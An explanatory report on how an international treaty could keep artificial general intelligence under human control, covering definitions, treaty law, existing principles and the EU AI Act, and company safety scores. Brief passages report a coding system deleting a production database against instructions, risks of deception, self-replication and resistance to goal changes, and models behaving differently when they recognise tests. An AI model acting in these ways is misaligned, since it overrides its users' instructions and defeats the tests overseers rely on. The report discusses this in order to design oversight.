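# What an international agreement would need to say to keep artificial general intelligence under control

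## Terms, and how a treaty obligation works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Leading companies are trying to build it, and some researchers fear that the people who run such a system could lose the ability to direct or stop it. An international agreement to control AGI would be a treaty in which states promise one another to prevent this loss of control, and to make the companies under their law prevent it too. As of October 2026, no such treaty exists. In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, published in October 2025, the American law professors Martin and Kelly noted that neither the Council of Europe's convention on AI nor the European Union's AI Act addresses AGI specifically. They argued for a separate, narrow and binding treaty, because one covering every risk of AI, from copyright to weapons, would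 involve too many interests at once.

Governments and companies often declare that AI must stay under human control, but these declarations do not yet oblige anyone to do anything. Turning them into obligations is difficult, partly because of the vocabulary of AI and partly because of how treaties work.

### AGI and superintelligence

States have not agreed on a legal definition of AGI, and researchers use several. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, describes AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the abilities of a well-educated adult and includes a test based on it. The test covers ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning,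 mathematics and memory. Each ability is worth a tenth of the total, and a full score counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent. GPT-5, from 2025 and since superseded, scored 57 per cent, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

This is useful as a research tool, but it would cause trouble as the trigger for a legal duty. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90 per cent, so it would fall outside the treaty however good it was at breaking into computers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some dangerous kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. They also leave the marking to human graders and expect people's estimates to differ, which would be a problem if the graders worked for rival governments.

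*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, since people differ in education, culture and tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count or how much computing the machine may use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the well-educated-adult test at least names its reference group, but leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used a cruder measure, treating AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

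Superintelligence means AI that exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since 29 September 2026, "super intelligence" has also been the official US replacement for the term "artificial intelligence", under an executive order announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's stated reason is that the new term better conveys the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", according to Goel (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*. The change binds only the executive branch and does not alter the statutory definition of AI, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains; the president's science adviser has 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of the new term. For now, delegations could disagree about whether a treaty clause on "super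 intelligence" covers all AI or only a hypothetical machine.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, shows that a term can be hard to apply even when everyone agrees on its meaning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so under the draft anyone who trains a model beyond the permitted limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Compliance then depends on the limits, which inspectors can measure, instead of the definition.

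Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, also avoids basing a global regime on a definition of AI and proposes tiers of risk, each with its own duties. Treaty drafters can also attach duties to a training threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training, or to a capability threshold, an ability a system shows in tests. Any of these can go out of date. The institute's drafters concede that a rule written only for machine learning might push researchers towards new methods that it doesn't cover.

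### Loss of control

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) examined definitions from governments, companies and researchers, found no consensus, and compared two that came out of long consultations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code's fuller wording, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a system's goals. The International AI Safety Report has a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

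The Playbook applies both definitions to a real event, in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The EU wording arguably covers the case, because the user had plainly failed to direct the system reliably. The Safety Report's wording does not, because people regained control easily. If a treaty obliged states to report every loss of control, the EU wording would produce a stream of notices about misbehaving software, while under the Safety Report's wording a notice might arrive too late for anyone to do much.

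A 2025 US Senate bill is broader still and includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". The Playbook grades events by severity: deviations that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" losses that do great damage but can still be contained, though not easily, and "strict" losses that are permanent. The boundaries between these grades are inexact, but grading would at least let a treaty require a log entry for a minor event and an emergency call for a serious one.

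Loss of control can also be gradual. The Safety Report uses "passive loss of control" for a society that relies on AI so heavily that human decisions stop mattering much. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting and reaching goals, and argues that people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. A shutdown switch does little to prevent this gradual loss. Experts disagree widely about how likely the more violent scenarios are, and some consider them implausible.

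### Forbidding a system and controlling one

A treaty can forbid states and companies to build a system, or it can set rules for how they handle a system that exists. People often call both aims "control", but they require different duties. A ban on building applies to an event, the training run, which at present needs thousands of specialised chips and so leaves traces. A duty to control lasts as long as the system does. The operator must keep monitoring the system, guard the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and preserve the means of stopping it. An operator can break that duty at any time through neglect, without buying new chips.

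The institute's draft takes the first course, and its supporting paper acknowledges the limits of this approach. Once someone has trained a system that could cause catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, and according to the paper this would probably require more invasive measures. Copying makes control harder still. The Safety Report notes that once a developer publishes model weights, nobody can recall every copy.

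Martin and Kelly's proposal falls between the two aims. They would regulate the conditions under which developers work on the most advanced models, with reporting and verification, and they mention calls for research in sealed facilities like those used for dangerous pathogens. These rules cover how a system is built, so an agreement would still need other clauses for what happens after the system leaves the laboratory.

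### From signature to withdrawal

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which the United States never ratified but largely accepts as customary law. The basic rule is that a treaty creates no duties for a state without its consent.

Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to it. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, but does not yet have to carry out the duties in it. The state accepts those duties later by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. The duties become binding only once the treaty enters into force, which happens when the conditions in its text are met. A state that has consented to be bound by a treaty in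 force is called a state party. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because some of the 44 named states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. If an AGI treaty required ratification by both the United States and China, either could keep it from entering into force. Without that condition, it could enter into force while the leading developers remained outside it.

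A state can also limit its obligations through a reservation, a statement made on joining that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. International law allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its purpose. If an AGI treaty didn't address reservations, a government might try to join while exempting its military systems. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this kind of problem by forbidding reservations to its articles.

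How a state can withdraw from a treaty depends mainly on the treaty's text. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Whether three months' notice would be enough in an AGI treaty depends on how far a departing state could get in that time with the chips, staff and models it already had.

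Governments that find all this too demanding can choose a looser agreement. Martin and Kelly describe a range from binding treaties to "soft law", which guides conduct without legal force, with framework conventions in between. In a framework convention, states first accept general aims and later negotiate precise duties in protocols. A control provision (a clause that obliges someone to keep an AI system under human direction or able to be stopped) could therefore be legally binding but require almost nothing until states agreed on a protocol. A voluntary commitment has no legal force. One example is the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on the day of the renaming order. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times reports that it specifies no penalties.

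### Results, efforts and the acts of companies

Lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to make an effort, which they usually call an obligation of conduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its parties to destroy their declared stockpiles, and a state with weapons left at the deadline has failed, however hard it tried. The duty to prevent genocide is an obligation of conduct. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state must use all means reasonably available to it, and found Serbia in breach because its authorities had done nothing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, despite their influence over the perpetrators.

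Duties of result and duties of effort both fit AGI badly when applied to control as a whole. "No party shall lose control of an AI system" is a duty of result, but other states could prove a breach only after control had been lost. The clause would also require a guarantee that nobody can give. The Safety Report finds that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviour. Governments could honestly promise that "each party shall make reasonable efforts to keep AI under control", but other governments would struggle to prove a breach. A treaty should probably require results in smaller matters within people's power instead, such as a completed shutdown test, a locked facility or a report delivered by a certain hour.

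Most of the people who would carry out those tasks work for companies, but treaties of this kind place duties on states, which must then pass them on through their own law. Article IV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires each party not to conduct training runs above the limits and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and requires its parties to enact criminal penalties. Without domestic law that binds companies, a government may be in breach of the treaty while the company responsible has broken no rule that a domestic court can apply.

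A state is not automatically responsible for what a company does. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of bodies that exercise governmental authority, and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for conduct that it later adopts as its own. A private laboratory that loses control of a model while acting on its own normally fits none of these descriptions. The state may still be responsible for its own failure, for instance if the treaty required it to license and inspect the laboratory and it did neither. If the treaty contained no such duty, the injured states might have little basis for a claim. Drafters can choose a stricter rule, as in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states internationally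 responsible for national activities in space even when private bodies carry them out, and requires continuing supervision of those bodies.

The clause should also specify which government must act, because a company may have its headquarters in one country, run its model in a second and serve customers in a third. Otherwise, each government can claim that another is responsible.

### Four questions for any clause

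Four questions bring these points together. Who owes the duty? What observable thing must that party do? Who checks? What follows a breach? Take an invented clause that would pass easily at a summit:

> AI shall remain under human control.

Its grammatical subject is AI, which cannot be party to a treaty, so nobody owes anything. "Human control" could mean a working off switch or the continued importance of human decisions in society, and the clause names no act that an outsider could observe. It gives nobody the right to look and attaches no consequence to failure. An equally invented redraft, with placeholder numbers, might run as follows:

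> (1) Each State party shall make it a crime to operate a listed system on its territory without a licence from its national authority. A listed system is one that reaches any test score in Annex A. (2) In a test every 90 days, the licence holder shall halt all running copies of the system within 15 minutes and keep them halted until its staff restart them. (3) The State party shall declare every site where a listed system runs. Inspectors from the treaty's agency shall choose the day of each test, attend it, and report the result to all parties within a week. (4) If a test fails, the State party shall suspend the licence within 24 hours and keep the system halted until it passes a new test. If the State party does not do so, the other parties shall stop exporting AI chips to it until it complies.

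In the redraft, the state on whose territory the system runs owes the duty and must impose it on the operator. An inspector with a stopwatch can check whether the system stopped in time. Each party formally reports its own sites in a declaration. The agency uses this to begin verification, which means gathering and checking evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations. A failed test has a consequence for the company, and a government that ignores the failure faces a separate consequence. The redraft doesn't mention AGI because Annex A serves as the definition, and the parties can revise the annex as tests improve.

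It covers much less than the original sentence. A successful halt shows that staff can stop the copies they know about while inspectors are present, but not that they can direct or correct the system the rest of the time. According to the Safety Report, leading models now regularly recognise evaluations as tests, and some behave differently when tested, so good behaviour in front of inspectors is weaker evidence than it looks. A stolen copy on an undeclared site would go untested unless other clauses covered the security of model weights and the search for hidden computers.

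## What existing principles and treaties require

Researchers, governments and international organisations have written about human control of AI since at least 2017. Most of the wording that addresses it directly is in non-binding documents. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty but covers control only as a secondary issue. The EU's AI Act puts enforceable duties on companies but none on governments outside the EU.

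### Principles and declarations

The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 came from a California conference that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised for AI researchers. Under the "Human Control" principle, people "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Under another, systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". An AGI treaty would have to regulate these systems, but the principle, like the invented summit clause, doesn't specify who must take the measures. The signatories were individuals who could not commit their employers or governments. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but its resolution created no duties either.

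The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own principles in 2019. It asked "AI actors", meaning the people and organisations that build or run AI, to adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". In 2024 it changed "human determination" to "human agency and oversight" and added that there should be mechanisms to ensure a system "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

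The OECD's override clause comes closer to a real control provision than any other non-binding text. It identifies who should act, and an outsider could test whether an override works. But the request applies only "as appropriate", and an OECD recommendation has no legal force. Governments that adhere to the principles share information about their policies with the OECD, which has no power to enter a data centre. China does not adhere to them. It accepted principles drawn from the 2019 version through the G20 group of large economies, but that version lacked the override clause.

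UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021 on behalf of 193 member states, which did not then include the United States. The recommendation allows people to hand over some control to AI systems, provided that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". As a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". It also calls on governments to ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to a person or an existing legal entity. This would stop a company from blaming its software for an accident, but it gives nobody the means to prevent the harm. Member states report to UNESCO on what they have done, so each government largely assesses itself, and there is no penalty for a poor report.

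The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is shorter and more directly about advanced AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it with the EU at a summit in Britain. They recognised that substantial risks could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also assigned developers of the most capable systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Human oversight appears only in a list of subjects that need attention. The governments promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but they did not agree on what a developer had to do if a test went badly. Treaty negotiators could still start from the declaration's description of the problem, which both the United States and China accepted.

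In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The first, led by the United States in March, encourages states to promote "human oversight" and gives the review of automated decisions as its example. Such a review would help someone whose benefit claim a computer had wrongly refused, but not an engineer trying to stop a system that resisted shutdown. The resolution also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. The second, led by China in July, mainly concerns help for developing countries. It repeats the first's aim of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI but adds no separate duty of control.

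Both resolutions leave out military AI, which the UN discusses separately. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the secretary-general published the UN's first report on military AI in 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, argues that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding regulation, and reports no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

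### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). Martin and Kelly criticised this treaty for not addressing AGI. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) points out that the convention, unlike the soft law before it, legally binds the states that ratify it.

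Article 1 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI aims to make the use and development of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. A loss of control that killed people would plainly affect human rights, so the subject is at least partly within the convention's scope. But the convention has no training or capability threshold, and it treats a powerful general system much as it treats software that sorts job applications. In both cases, its requirements depend on how the system might affect people's rights.

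**Scope.** Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to AI used by its public authorities and by private bodies acting on their behalf. For all other private companies, the party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and may change the declaration later.

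This choice matters a great deal for AGI because private companies are building most of the leading systems. Two governments could both comply even if one licensed its laboratories and the other used much lighter measures. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces the treatment of public authorities and private actors to the convention's origin in a human rights organisation. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) warns that unclear scope makes the law less predictable, a problem it considers more serious because companies do so much of the development.

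Article 3 also contains three exemptions:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it must still respect international law. Opinio Juris calls this a blanket exemption and notes that, according to the explanatory report, it applies whatever type of entity carries out the work. A company that builds a system for an intelligence service could therefore fall outside the convention.
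- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is also outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption covers much of the period in which a laboratory might first lose control of a system. The exception for testing helps somewhat. If a model broke out of a test and attacked a hospital's computers, other governments could argue that the test had endangered people's rights and that the convention applied, but probably only after the attack. It is also unclear whether a company that uses a model only for its own research has made it "available for use".

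Article 8 of the convention comes closest to a control provision. It requires each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The state clearly owes this duty, but it has wide discretion to decide what is adequate. The convention does not require a shutdown test, or even that anyone have the authority to order a shutdown.

Article 16 is more demanding. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and these must include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use and after major changes. Each party must assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that carefully considered a ban and decided against it would have met this requirement.

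Article 26 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each party to set up or designate at least one independent body, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance. Governments therefore supervise themselves, although critics at home can hold them to the independence requirement. Under Article 24, a party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors. If parties disagree about what the convention requires, Article 29 directs them to negotiate or use other peaceful means of their choice. The convention sets no penalty for a breach, though the ordinary international rules on state responsibility would apply.

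The convention is stricter about reservations, allowing only a limited one for federal states. Few governments would have much need for reservations, though, given how much Article 3 already excludes. A party can leave on about three months' notice.

The Council of Europe's convention had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). They include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Because China took no part in the negotiations, it could join only by invitation. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three.

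The Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no date of entry into force for the EU. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified the convention. He overlooked the EU's ratification, but his statement suggests that few if any states had ratified it by then. So even the modest duties in Articles 8 and 16 do not appear to bind anybody yet.

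States could still build on the convention. The Conference of the Parties may consider supplementing it, and a protocol on highly capable systems could add the missing tests and inspections. The states negotiating it would have to bring in China and decide whether to keep the exemptions for security and defence, because a military AGI could be as hard to control as a civilian one.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

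China has launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Others followed, and in November a spokesman for China's foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists neither the United States nor any EU country as a member.

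InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control the day after the signing. The agreement apparently contains no such duty, as Magliveras goes through its main articles and describes none. Article 2 commits the organisation to a "human-centric approach" and to addressing the risks of AI collectively. Article 3 gives it tasks such as matching the supply of AI with demand, helping members to build expertise, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating governance rules and technical standards. It also confines the organisation to civilian AI. Magliveras may have left out a phrase, but probably not a system of inspections or a licensing requirement.

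Magliveras suggests that the organisation might later produce legally binding principles and guidelines without another treaty. Its Council, made up of the member states, aims for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would carry a decision. The agreement's wording and the Council's rules would determine whether such a decision could impose a new duty on a member that had voted against it.

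WAICO would need considerable changes to act as an inspectorate. Article 5 gives it only the Council and a secretariat, although the Council can create subsidiary bodies. Article 9 allows it to accept money from corporations if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's work. An agency judging whether an AI company was controlling its models would probably need a stricter funding rule. The agreement is firmer on withdrawal than the Council of Europe convention, since a departing member must give at least a year's notice.

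The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved it in early November 2026, and the foreign ministry says China was the first to ratify. Russia's government has accepted it too, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), which says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026. The report gives the same date for the Russian decree, however, so it may conflate the two. Unless another state has also ratified, the agreement is one ratification short. Magliveras worries that an organisation could start work with only three members and struggle to attract the rest. With three members the organisation would legally exist, but they would still have no reported duty to keep a system under control.

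### The EU AI Act

Unlike all of these texts, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a regulator that can investigate and fine developers. As EU law, it applies directly to companies, and it sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities. The company that supplies the model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

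The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises compliance with these duties. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the supplier to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order a recall. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

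The EU AI Act is less complete on control itself. Its most concrete provision, Article 14, requires that people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". But the Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as hiring or running power grids, so the duty does not apply to a general-purpose model merely because it is very capable. Suppliers of those models must instead assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control among these risks. The Act itself does not require a timed demonstration that a supplier can halt every copy of its model.

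A company in California or Hangzhou that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has the same duties under the Act as a French one, and must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Act can also apply when a foreign system's output is used in the EU. A company with many European customers has a strong reason to comply. Since it normally trains one model for the whole world, people elsewhere may benefit from any tests it runs to comply.

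The Act's dependence on market access also limits its reach. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and research and development before a model reaches the market. If a foreign laboratory built a very capable model and used it only at home, without affecting people or products in the EU, the Commission would have little basis to act. A company could also withhold a model from Europe to avoid the rules. Even if a recall succeeded in removing a model from European customers, copies in other countries would keep running.

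The AI Act also creates no duties between the EU and other governments. If a foreign government allowed one of its companies to lose control of a model, the EU would have no claim against that government under the Act. The Council of Europe convention could eventually create some such duties, but the EU does not plan to go beyond its existing law at home. The draft decision on ratification provided for the EU to implement the convention only through specified measures, chiefly the AI Act, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025).

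### Whether principles lead to law

*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), by the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, makes the best-known argument against relying on principles. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that such principles could work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacked. Doctors share the basic aim of protecting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient, whereas developers owe duties largely to their employer and its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, which has given its abstract rules practical meaning, and tested methods for applying them. If a doctor ignores the rules, a professional body can revoke their licence and a court can award damages.

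Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on broad principles can hide disagreement about what they mean. The texts adopted since then support his warning. The General Assembly's idea of oversight includes reviewing automated decisions. UNESCO puts more weight on human responsibility, while Article 14 of the AI Act calls for somebody who can press a stop button. A government could support "human oversight" in all three forums without agreeing to keep an advanced system under control. Mittelstadt's argument about enforcement would still hold if most developers had kept their own promises, because nobody could compel the others to do so.

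Defenders of soft law reply that states often need to agree on non-binding principles before they will accept binding obligations. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and binding covenants based on it entered into force in 1976. The process was much faster for outer space, where a 1963 declaration of principles led to a treaty that entered into force in 1967. Non-binding texts can also attract governments that would refuse a treaty at first, and they are easier to revise while a technology is changing quickly.

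Existing AI rules offer some evidence for this reply. The Council of Europe convention and the AI Act both define an AI system much as the OECD does. The Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control" reappears in the AI Act's preamble, in a passage on the risks of general-purpose models. The EU adopted the Act only seven months after the summit, so a description that the United States and China had both accepted soon became part of the explanation of an enforceable law.

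But mainly the vocabulary carried over. The duties to test and report, and the fines for breaching them, came from a European legislative process that had begun in 2021, with a parliament and a regulator able to turn general aims into rules. No international body has comparable powers over AI. Mittelstadt argues only that principles are insufficient without institutions to enforce them, and defenders of soft law mostly agree that it has to become binding at some point. The disagreement is about whether that will happen soon enough. A wait of 28 years would be hard to defend if companies build AGI much sooner, and a declaration can delay a treaty if governments treat it as a substitute.

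The table compares what each text requires on control.

| Text | Who owes the duty? | What must they do? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles (2017) | Nobody in particular | Keep delegation a human choice; strictly control self-improving systems | Nobody | Nothing |
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | Developers and operators, without legal force | Keep the means to override, repair or decommission a harmful system | Governments share information; no inspections | No penalty |
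| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Member states, without legal force | Keep people responsible; do not cede life and death decisions | States report on themselves | No penalty |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Developers, in general terms and without legal force | Test systems for safety | Nobody | Nothing |
| General Assembly resolutions (2024) | States, without legal force | Promote human oversight, such as review of automated decisions | Nobody | Nothing |
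| Council of Europe convention (2024) | State parties, once it is in force | Ensure "adequate" oversight, manage risks, consider bans | National bodies; a conference that receives reports | Negotiation; no set penalty |
| WAICO agreement (2026) | Nobody, on Magliveras's account | No duty of control reported | No inspections reported | No penalty reported |
| EU AI Act (2024), most capable models | Companies that place the models on the EU market | Test, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The AI Office | Fines, restrictions on sale, recall from the EU market |

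## What developers have done under voluntary commitments

Mittelstadt argued that principles would do little for AI without institutions to enforce them. The conduct of leading developers since 2023 provides a partial test of this claim, because they have made many promises that no court or agency could enforce. Researchers have scored companies against some of these promises, and several incidents in 2026 showed how long developers could take to notice a failure and tell the people it affected.

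### An experiment with a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a professional code changes what software developers say they would do. They used the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which has had one since 1972. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a fictional company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

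All the participants then considered the same 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from programmers' questions on an online forum. For each one, they chose between two courses of action or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any dilemma, among either students or professionals. This held when the researchers left out two students who had apparently spent little time on the material.

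One dilemma put to software professionals resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen a code of ethics, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. Developers would face a similar temptation under an AI treaty that relied on safety tests, since they could prepare a model to do well only on the test.

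The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, groups of about 50 would reliably reveal only a shift of almost 30 percentage points or more in a two-way choice. The researchers also measured intentions rather than conduct. The comparison group had read that its employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics, rather than with no mention of ethics. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

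None of the 19 students who afterwards mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Volkswagen had by then paid about $30 billion. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a known case with real consequences influences people more than a list of principles.

### Scoring companies against their promises

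In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments relevant to control include testing new models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent.

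The companies did worst on the security of model weights, which matters for control because a thief with the weights can run the model anywhere. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results, but only the lower figure is consistent with the companies' individual scores. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the US government.

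These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and Wang and colleagues accept that secrecy about security can be reasonable. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of a partnership with a child-safety organisation, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many companies scored full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they had no models that generate them.

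The researchers attribute part of the problem to the commitments themselves, which often did not specify what would count as fulfilling them. Nobody created a mechanism to monitor the companies or report on their progress.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader and more recent assessment from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026, including answers from the five companies that returned a questionnaire. One area, "existential safety", covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and research on how to do so. The table shows these grades beside the earlier scores.

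| Company | White House indicators met, to end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, overall grade, 2026 | AI Safety Index, existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F |
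| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F |

One American, one Chinese and one European company received the failing overall grades, so the problem isn't confined to one country. Reviewers also found weaknesses in how companies assign the power to stop a project. OpenAI's leadership could override its safety advisory group, and it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a model's release without the executives' agreement. The redraft in the first section avoids this uncertainty by making the state responsible for suspending the licence.

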